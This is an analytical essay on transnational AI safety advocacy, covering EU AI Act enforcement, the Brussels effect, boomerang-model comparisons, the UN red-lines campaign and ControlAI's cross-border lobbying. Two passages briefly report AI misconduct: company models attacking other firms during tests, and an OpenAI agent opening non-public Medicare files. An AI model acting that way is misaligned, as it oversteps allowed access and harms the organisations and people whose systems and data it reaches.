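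*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) shows how closely the lobbying and research groups worked together. Three of its six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also involved in the Code. The paper states that the study began before his role in the Code and was unrelated to it, so the overlap is evidence of contact but not of improper influence.

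The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an early academic analysis, had questioned whether the Commission could enforce such rules at all. On paper its powers are considerable. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that in extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, and that it is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

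The first formal requests for information went out within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

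The Commission asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suggested that talk of AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its request, which is not itself a finding that anyone has broken the law.

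Advocates kept working on the less visible rules. In April 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gave the Future of Life Institute's comments on the procedures for testing models and penalising companies. By August the AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, two subjects on the institute's March 2022 list of ten topics.

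### The Brussels effect, in law and in business

Advocates' third step depends on the tendency of EU rules to become global standards without a treaty, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. In its legal (*de jure*) form, other governments copy the EU's rules. In its commercial (*de facto*) form, companies apply the European standard everywhere because this is cheaper or simpler than running two systems.

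The EU's data protection regulation is the usual example of European rules influencing both foreign laws and companies' practices worldwide. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide. According to Bradford's theory, the Brussels effect requires a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. Companies must also find it hard to move their business elsewhere, and hard or costly to separate what they sell in Europe from what they sell in other places.

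People in the AI safety network had thought about this from the beginning. In 2022, Anderljung and Charlotte Siegmann wrote a report on how the effect might work for AI, and Crum describes them as particularly confident about the Act's influence abroad. CFG urged negotiators to keep foundation models in the Act partly because this would let the EU "set a global standard". The LessWrong author likewise called the Code "potentially a global reference point" and told researchers outside Europe that they could submit comments too.

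In a much more pessimistic reply to that post, an EU citizen agreed that in an ideal world European rules could become a global standard, but expected them to have little effect on companies based elsewhere. Developers who believed they were in a race that only one of them could win might not value access to European customers enough to change their safety policies. They could leave the EU or withhold their newest models. Other countries would then see Europe falling behind and decide not to adopt similar rules. This is a serious objection to using market leverage on AI, because the pressure would be weakest when a developer thought it was close to building the most powerful and dangerous systems.

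There is little evidence so far for the legal form. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and that Norway was incorporating it. Canada and Brazil had similar bills, but neither had become law when she wrote. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that uses the language of risk and transparency but does not require the EU's demanding inspections before launch. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland chose lighter approaches, and the Trump administration was removing rules. Bologa thought a scandal or serious accident could still make the Act attractive as a ready-made model.

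In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to measure the effect, but expected it to be weaker than it had been for data protection. Privacy law dealt with fairly well-understood harms, whereas the risks of AI are much more uncertain, and the Act leaves many of its provisions open. He expected governments to learn from each other's experiments and copy selectively. Mok adds that many countries now want their own models and data rules, which gives them less reason to adopt Europe's. Almada and Radu had been more optimistic that the Act would spread, but feared that other countries would also copy its weak protection of fundamental rights.

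The commercial form matters more for leverage over American companies. Neither these papers nor the reports on the Commission's requests identify a US developer that changed its worldwide conduct because of the Act, so the claim remains unproven. Signing the Code shows how a company intends to comply in Europe, but it doesn't show that the company has changed its general conduct.

EU rules probably have at least some effect elsewhere, because a company usually trains a model once for all its markets. If it improves security or runs an extra risk assessment to comply with EU rules, customers in other countries benefit too. Release dates are easier to vary by market, because a company can launch in the United States first and in Europe months later.

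A signatory may also have had little to change. The commenter who had followed the drafting observed that, apart from copyright, most of the Code was in line with safety policies that companies had already adopted voluntarily, as sixteen of them had promised to do in Seoul. To separate the Act's effect from that of earlier policies, researchers would need to find a practice that a company had not already promised, began only after the rules applied, and also used outside Europe. The safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic adopt after the 2026 requests are an obvious place to look, although both companies also had their own good reasons to tighten controls after their models attacked other firms.

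## The boomerang pattern tested on AI safety

European regulators can now demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, under rules that American advocates helped to obtain. This looks like a boomerang, in which people who can't move their own government find allies abroad who press it from outside. But a campaign can cross a border without following that route. The Argentine case suggests four questions to ask of any other:

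1. Did the home government block the group, by refusing, ignoring or repressing it?
2. Did the blocked group itself seek allies abroad?
3. Did a foreign government or international body then press the home government?
4. Did the home government change course?

The third question distinguishes a boomerang from ordinary publicity. *The path of the boomerang*, a study of human rights campaigns, asks whether "naming and shaming" changes a government's behaviour directly or through the indirect route that defines a boomerang, by provoking other states and international organisations to press that government.

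No published study seems to have applied these questions to AI safety, so the verdicts below are an interpretation of public events. Argentina is included for comparison.

| Case | Blocked at home? | Sought allies abroad? | Foreign pressure on the home government? | Home government changed course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1976–1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US advocates and federal AI policy | No | No | No | No |
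| US-based groups in Brussels | No | Yes | No | No |
| Call for AI red lines at the UN | No | Yes | No | No |
| Australia's Medicare inquiry | No | No | No, on a company | No |

Several of these verdicts are debatable, especially those in the first column.

### Washington closes one door

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, and some politicians have tried to stop the states from acting in its place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

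Advocates of regulation had good reason to feel blocked by the White House, but they could still contest legislation in Congress and the states, even if they sometimes lost. In Congress, the vote on the ban went overwhelmingly their way. California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models, failed in 2024, but the state passed a narrower law the following year.

Sikkink (2005) later refined the idea of a blocked channel in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, which compares civil rights activists in the American South with groups that go abroad. The activists could not defeat segregationists locally, so they used tactics meant to provoke the federal government into intervening. AI advocates have done the opposite, turning from an unhelpful federal government to the states. A federal override of state laws would close that route, which is why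 the fight over it matters so much to them.

The opponents of the ban did not need foreign help because they could work through American institutions. State attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban, and senators voted it down, which changed federal policy for a time. I found no public evidence that American advocates asked a foreign government to intervene, and such a request might have hurt them. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump used his speech to the United Nations in September 2026 to oppose international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme".

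### Groups that went to Brussels early

The American groups that lobbied on the EU AI Act fit the pattern better on the second question, since they found European allies and worked with them for years, but they fit it poorly on the first. The Future of Life Institute sent its first position paper to Brussels in August 2021 because the Commission had a bill under negotiation. Congress did not debate overriding state laws until four years later. By the time the EU adopted the Act in 2024, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, so the US government was not closed to the subject.

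The institute also had its own staff in Europe. OpenGlobalRights' *Multiple boomerangs* calls a similar arrangement among human rights groups an "internal boomerang", in which organisations based in the global north open offices in the global south instead of relying on partners there. An organisation that does this gains speed and control but loses the independent partner who might have disagreed with it.

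The answer to the third question is also no. The Act puts duties on companies and requires nothing of the American government, which has since moved further away from regulation.

### The call for red lines

The most ambitious attempt to use an international body began on 22 September 2025. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign at the UN's eightieth-anniversary meeting, according to its press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). The organisers asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning AI uses or behaviours that are prohibited under all circumstances, and to have the agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

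Fast Company (2025) reported more than 200 signatories and 70 partner organisations at the launch. It named three coordinators: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. By July 2026 the campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, claimed more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several leading Chinese researchers. PauseAI and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed.

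All eleven heads of state and ministers on the list had left office, so they could lend prestige and make telephone calls but could not commit a country to anything.

The organisers left the definitions to scientists and diplomats and did not endorse particular red lines. Their examples included bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Leaving the definitions open made the call easier to sign, but it also put off the hardest part of the negotiation, since governments that support red lines in principle can still disagree about every specific one.

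The organisers' plan also fell short of the demand. The signatories asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but even if the plan had fully succeeded, it would only have started treaty talks by then, through either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them.

By July 2026 the organisers reported contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. Some support from officials followed:

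- **7 September 2026.** The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported.
- **21 September.** Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Canada, Germany, South Africa and Australia among their countries. The leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance.
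- **23 November.** At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

None of these steps bound anyone. Guterres's new deadline falls almost a year after the campaign's, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the leaders' call. Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), and he and Støre chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. An invitation to join a statement is very mild pressure, and Trump rejected the idea the next day. The table therefore has "No" in the third column as well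 as the fourth.

Negotiations over autonomous weapons show how slow this route can be. One of the campaign's example red lines was a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to keep discussing such weapons until 2028, without promising binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talk "for the 14th year".

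The organisers point out that campaigners won a landmine treaty in 1997 without the largest military powers, but that precedent is a poor guide to AI treaties. A country that signed the landmine treaty gave up its own mines, which helped people even if the United States stayed out. Most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the companies that matter most, unless its members used access to their markets as leverage.

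It is also unclear which home government the campaign was trying to influence. The usual answer would be the US government, but CeSIA, which manages the campaign with The Future Society, is French. Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the French government seemed to have made interfering with AI safety efforts a central priority. A Paris group that failed to persuade its own ministers and then went to the UN would fit the boomerang pattern fairly well. But the organisers did not single out France, and they welcomed its decision to make AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency in 2026. If France was the target, the campaign has had little success so far, since France did not sign the leaders' call.

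The campaign better fits the model in *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016), in which campaigns run from the international level to the local and back again. International organisations start them when they meet an obstacle in international policy, and then look for local partners. The red lines organisers likewise began with a global demand and then looked for governments to take it up. This affects their legitimacy, because a campaign can reasonably claim to speak for local people when they have asked for its help, but an inverse campaign has to earn that claim in some other way. Groups from Nepal, Bangladesh and The Gambia signed the call, but their signatures don't show that they helped decide its demands.

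### Australia acts without being asked

In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia began an inquiry. The inquiry put foreign government pressure on an American company over its AI's behaviour, as many advocates had wanted for years, but no advocacy network started it. Australia had been wronged directly and had its own reasons to act.

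Sikkink describes a partly similar case. When Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, visited Scandinavia in 1998, the Swedish and Finnish governments asked him to investigate the disappearance of a Swede and a Finn two decades earlier. Those governments also had a national interest, but relatives and human rights activists had made the two cases famous and recruited allies at the top of both governments. Without them, the subject might never have come up. The Medicare case did not include a campaign like this.

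This makes it a useful comparison. If a state presses an AI company without prompting from advocates, similar pressure elsewhere is weak evidence that advocates caused that pressure. A network may still influence what happens next, for instance by giving investigators technical advice or telling the public what the incident means. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also signed Stubb and Støre's call. His signature shows that he supported international rules, but not who persuaded him.

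### Companies as targets, and advocates who can speak freely

AI safety departs from the original pattern in two ways. First, the target is often a company. Scholars had already extended the theory to cover this. *Boomerang politics* (den Hond and de Bakker, 2012) distinguishes the *ultimate* target, whose conduct activists want to change, from the *primary* target, which they pressure to influence the ultimate target. Either can be a state or a company.

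One example is Gildan, a Canadian clothing company with factories in Honduras. Workers there could not settle their complaints with local managers, so they went to a Honduran women's rights group, which worked with a network in Canada. A television programme made the abuses public in Canada in January 2002. The campaigners then recruited Amnesty International, Oxfam and an investment fund that held Gildan shares. Gildan adopted one labour standard after another, closed the factory, then reopened a different one and promised to give the former workers preference.

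AI safety seems to fit the boomerang pattern better if companies can count as ultimate targets. The EU is then the primary target and OpenAI or Google the ultimate one, and the answer to the third question is yes for Brussels and Australia. The fourth question remains open. No American developer is known to have changed its worldwide conduct because of European law, and it would be hard to tell whether any change at OpenAI after the Medicare incident came from outside pressure or from the company's own alarm at what its agent had done.

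The comparison is still imperfect because Gildan's workers were the injured party and started the campaign themselves, while most AI safety advocates speak for people who may be harmed later and who have not asked them to. In den Hond and de Bakker's general model, activists likewise act on behalf of affected parties.

The second departure is that the advocates can campaign at home. The Argentine families risked abduction if they complained in their own country. AI safety advocates in London or Washington can publish what they like, meet legislators and place staff in government offices. They may still lose, but repression doesn't drive them abroad. Foreign governments also don't depend on them for facts that their own government is hiding. The secrets that matter are mostly inside companies, and it is employees and outside testers who can pass them on.

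### Choosing the friendliest forum

A simpler explanation is that advocates work wherever they expect to make the most progress, which political scientists call venue shopping. The boomerang pattern predicts that a group will try at home first, go abroad after its government refuses, and ultimately aim to change that government's position. If the group is venue shopping, it may instead start abroad, work in several forums at once, and never bring the issue home.

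Leicht's account of 2022 to 2024 supports the second description. Organisations worried about frontier AI saw ChatGPT's release as a political opening, and he describes the results in California, Washington, London and Brussels over the same two years. They worked in these places at the same time because the openings came at the same time. The red lines organisers were just as flexible, and their plan listed the G7, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the summit in India and two UN bodies as complementary routes. Governments are flexible too. Stubb personally favoured a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, while Støre thought the G7 and G20 could be more focused.

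Sikkink's typology, which sorts campaigns by whether institutions are open or closed to activists at home and abroad, helps explain this. Boomerangs occur where domestic institutions are closed and international ones are open. Where both are open, she expects "insider-outsider coalitions", in which activists concentrate on domestic politics and keep international work as a supplement or a backup. Much AI safety advocacy fits this category, particularly in Britain in 2023. The American groups in Brussels fit it less neatly, because they did not treat foreign work as a backup.

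Venue shopping is hard to test as an explanation because almost any forum advocates choose can look like the friendliest one afterwards. A researcher would have to rate the forums before seeing where advocates went. The UN would probably have scored badly in 2025, after more than a decade of fruitless talks on autonomous weapons, but advocates went there anyway. They may have valued its near-universal membership more than the chance of quick success.

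Going to a friendly forum can also hurt advocates elsewhere. Leicht argues that safety advocates in Europe, who mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, had to defend the whole AI Act alongside a broad civil society coalition when it nearly failed. Industry and right-wing parties then associated them with provisions they had not asked for. In California, the fight over SB 1047 left opponents who now know each other and can mobilise faster. He concludes that advocates should have put more effort into institutions such as the AI safety institutes. Part of that advice now looks weaker, since the American institute lost "safety" from its name within a few months, though it survived a change of president.

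### Pressure in the other direction

Companies can use the same route to weaken foreign regulations, by complaining to their own government, which then presses the foreign government. Gready, in *Conceptualising Globalisation and Human Rights*, argues that the powerful as well as the powerless can start boomerangs, and that boomerangs can undermine rights as well as protect them.

A clear example came from Canada in June 2025, although the issue was tax and not AI safety. Canada was about to collect a digital services tax that fell mainly on large American technology companies, which had long objected to it. Trump broke off trade talks, and within days Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax. The answer to three of the four questions is "Yes", since the companies sought a stronger ally, the ally pressed the foreign government, and that government gave way. The first is doubtful, because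 the companies had plenty of access to Canadian officials, even though they had not got what they wanted.

American pressure has had more mixed results on AI rules. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The pressure may have softened the text, but the EU still published the Code in July, and the legal duties behind it applied on schedule in August. Britain, by contrast, reportedly delayed its AI legislation to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, it changed course without an explicit threat, which makes American influence harder to document than in Canada.

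Opponents of regulation could also build their own networks. Hall and colleagues describe conservative groups that have copied the methods of progressive ones, including CitizenGo, a petition organisation with 18 million members. Technology companies have less need for such networks because they have trade associations in Brussels and a US president who will threaten tariffs. They can skip the slow work of gathering testimony and shaming officials. American advocates who want the EU to stand firm have nothing comparable to offer it.

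### The case for keeping the boomerang

A defender of the boomerang pattern could still cite Sikkink's broad reading of a blocked channel. She treats unresponsiveness at home as a reason to go abroad, and gives feminist and indigenous groups as examples. She also argues that a democracy can be closed on one issue while open on others. Chile was a democracy again by the 1990s, but an amnesty law kept victims of the dictatorship from getting justice in its courts. They took their cases to Spain, whose warrant led to General Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998. That arrest helped reopen hundreds of cases in Chile.

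On this reading, the United States has been a democracy closed to AI safety advocates since January 2025. Its president rejects international control and has tried to disable state laws, so advocates turn to Europe and the UN, which press American companies. The red lines campaign is only fourteen months old, whereas the inspectors did not visit Argentina until more than three years after the coup. A lack of results may just mean that the pressure has not had enough time to work.

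The point about time is fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about the last column of the table. The rest of the argument depends on the order of events. The Chileans went to Spain because of the amnesty, but the main American groups were in Brussels years before the federal government turned against them. The government's turn therefore can't explain why they went, though it might explain why they stayed or why the UN became more attractive in 2025.

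If it did, American groups should have moved money and staff abroad after January 2025. The little evidence available suggests they did not. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute was advertising to American voters, which would be odd if it thought the American political system was closed to it. But one campaign doesn't show how a group divides its budget, and Sikkink stresses that what counts is how activists perceive their opportunities. A better test would compare each group's spending by country before and after the change of president, and ask the people who made those decisions whether they had given up on influencing Washington.

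## Copying a campaign from one country to the next

Activists can also adopt wording, tactics or organisational forms developed in another country and use them on their own legislators, without anybody pressing a foreign government. This is called diffusion. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, in *The New Transnational Activism* (2005), distinguishes diffusion through personal ties, in which people who trust each other pass a tactic on, from diffusion through the media, in which strangers hear about it and imitate it. People probably learn more detail through personal ties, because they can ask those who used the tactic first, but the media reach many more people.

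The best-documented example in AI safety is ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It developed its method on the British Parliament and then took it to Canada, Germany and the United States.

### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. A study on the Effective Altruism Forum, by lgonza and a co-author, describes the part aimed at legislators as a funnel:

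1. Staff contact every lawmaker, including those they have no connection to.
2. They brief those who agree to meet on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
3. They ask each lawmaker to sign a campaign statement.
4. They encourage supporters to speak about the risk in public.
5. Supporters secure debates, propose amendments and introduce bills.

ControlAI's staff started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from members of the Commons and Lords and 32 from members of the devolved legislatures. The organisation had 9 to 15 employees during this time, and about three of them worked on persuading British lawmakers. Nearly half of the politicians they briefed who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. This is a high rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting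 about extinction are probably easier to persuade than those who do not.

The British statement is milder than the group's own aims. It cites the extinction warning from scientists and chief executives, says superintelligent systems would compromise security, and asks the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". This is accountability politics, because Labour made that promise before the 2024 election. The statement does not mention a ban, so a Labour member could sign it as a reminder of party policy and a Conservative as a criticism of the government.

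Supporters also had aims of their own. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, is one of the campaign's leading advocates in Parliament. She told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January, in which a speaker urged the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath began by thanking ControlAI for its support and asked about plans for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His thanks are useful evidence of the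 group's involvement because they don't come from its own publicity.

On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel later encouraged the Lords to take up the idea in the autumn, so it had evidently not got through the Commons. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

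### A bill without a government behind it

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, under a rule that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had written the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict its "precursors", and require the government to seek an international ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

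The drafters defined superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Under this definition, a court wouldn't have to measure a machine's intelligence. But a regulator trying to prevent such a system would still have to predict, before it was built, whether it could do these things.

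The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It told Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to reconsider. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they also wanted him to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Their letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because they asked for this particular bill.

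The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but the debate probably did not take place. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would have been wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Bills of this kind usually come at the end of a crowded Friday list, and if MPs run out of time to debate one, a single objection can stop it. The bill has not become law and is very unlikely to do so without government support.

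Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to ask for binding rules and for British leadership through the G20. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he would put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from his office at 10 Downing Street, lists four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. None of them is a ban, so the campaigners got the forum they had asked for but not the policy. Burnham attributed his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and did not mention ControlAI.

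In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the campaign has clearly put an issue on the agenda and may have helped to change the government's official position, but it has not changed the law. The study on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests one reason. It counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI for the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. The study acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because companies go to ministers and ControlAI goes mainly to backbenchers. But lobbying backbenchers is also a limited method, since they can introduce a bill while ministers largely decide whether Parliament has time to pass it.

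### Canada gets its own version

In Canada, ControlAI's work is led by someone with local ties, Samuel Buteau, who had been a safety scientist at Mila in Montreal and worked there with Yoshua Bengio. In just over nine months the group briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, according to ControlAI, and Buteau alone briefed 34 of them in February 2026. Its representatives also testified before two Senate and two House of Commons committees.

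The requests made at one Canadian hearing closely matched those made in London. On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture appeared before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Leahy told members that he was also an adviser to ControlAI, and Alfour said he had helped found it. The committee's *Evidence* (2025) records Leahy's three recommendations that Canada publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause extinction, negotiate an international agreement to prohibit it, and prevent superintelligence from being developed "on its soil". Five weeks later, the speaker in the Lords made the same three requests in a different order and also used the phrase "on its soil".

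Leahy adapted the argument to his Canadian audience by comparing AI to the hole in the ozone layer and praising the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. One committee member asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others didn't. Alfour replied that no country could control a superintelligence, so a country that built one would endanger itself. This answer is important to the campaign's method because legislators who don't believe it will see a national ban as a sacrifice.

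ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writing on LessWrong as Andrea (2026), claimed that the group's work "led to" a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The hearing transcript supports a weaker claim. The committee had approved a broad study of AI and its regulation in September 2025, and one member remarked that earlier witnesses had expressed very different opinions, some very positive. ControlAI may have helped get its allies invited, or even encouraged the study, but the transcript doesn't show who proposed the invitations or the study.

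### The German page that said "Canada"

The campaign statements are better evidence of copying than the speeches. The table compares the British text with the Canadian and German texts, which both come from ControlAI pages titled *Campaign Statement*.

| | Britain | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of the version** | May 2026 | June 2026 | April 2026 |
| **Danger of superintelligence** | "would compromise national and global security" | can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | Same as Canada |
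| **Demand** | Binding regulation, as promised | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence | Same as Canada |
| **Country that should act** | The UK | Canada | Canada |
| **Supporters** | 125 lawmakers | 13 entries, one on behalf of a whole party's MPs | 1 |

The German entry in the fourth row is a mistake by ControlAI's staff. On 27 April 2026 the German version said that protecting Germans must be a priority, but then that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement. It also invited members of the House of Lords to sign, and offered legislators a draft bill that ControlAI had already presented to "No. 10", the British prime minister's office. Whoever made the page seems to have started with the British one, pasted in the Canadian statement and changed the nationality in only one place. Even if ControlAI has since corrected the page, the April version is evidence of how the group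 worked.

Some of the wording probably came from British legislation. The Canadian and German pages define superintelligence in almost the same words as Sobel's March amendment, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes. By September, the British bill's drafters had replaced this definition with the more legalistic one about human authorities.

ControlAI's demand became stronger outside Britain. In Britain, ControlAI complained that the government had broken a promise, but it could not reuse that complaint in countries whose governments had made no such promise. In Canada, it asked for an international prohibition from the start.

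Miotti wrote in March 2026 that early results "show that our playbook can be replicated across borders". This seems right for briefings, since the group had reached more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany with one employee in each country. The evidence on signatures is weaker. At the beginning of June the Canadian page had only 13 entries, including the former ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. One entry was from Martin Champoux on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025, so counting them individually would bring the total to more than 30. That is still only about a quarter of the number of lawmakers ControlAI had briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. But the Canadian list was new and the statement asked for more, so it is too early to say that the method works worse there.

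### American bills and the charge of foreign influence

In the United States, ControlAI had the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees, who met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in roughly nine months. ControlAI shared a draft bill with offices of both parties, Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. It also advised on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Neither that bill nor its House counterpart had left committee by November, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported.

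Opponents used the British connection against the American bill. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated a claim that the bill was drafted in London, and presented the similar language in the two countries as a British socialist import. But the TIME passage it quotes says only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. The bills also use different definitions. The House version of the American bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, while the British bill refers only to damage to national security.

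Using identical wording saves a small organisation time and can help legislators feel part of an international effort, but the article shows that it also gives opponents evidence that the idea came from abroad. The campaigners Keck and Sikkink studied had some protection against this charge when local victims made the demand first, whereas ControlAI has to find local supporters after writing the text.

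The two bills also received attention abroad. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered them together as parts of one trend. A legislator elsewhere could get the idea from such an article without meeting ControlAI's staff, which would be diffusion through the media in Tarrow's sense. In the documented cases, however, ControlAI had sent someone to explain the proposal in person.

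### How unusual are 125 signatures?

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether ControlAI's British results were good by ordinary standards. They compared it with eight other campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political context, and collected figures on signatures, duration and staff. They also considered what advantages each campaign had at launch and how much it asked of politicians.

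Three of the eight sought support mainly from members of Parliament and had enough information on staff for a rough calculation. The last column below divides the number of supporters by the staff-years spent on parliamentary work. ControlAI had three people working for 16 months, or four staff-years, and gained 125 supporters, which is about 31 per staff-year.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff-year |
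|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | about 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | about 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

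The paper concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most resource-efficient it had found. It was certainly fast for a group of its size. But on this calculation, Zero Hour was at least roughly as efficient at Westminster, and the People's Pledge was close behind. The figures are approximate, and Zero Hour also relied on many volunteers, so small differences mean little.

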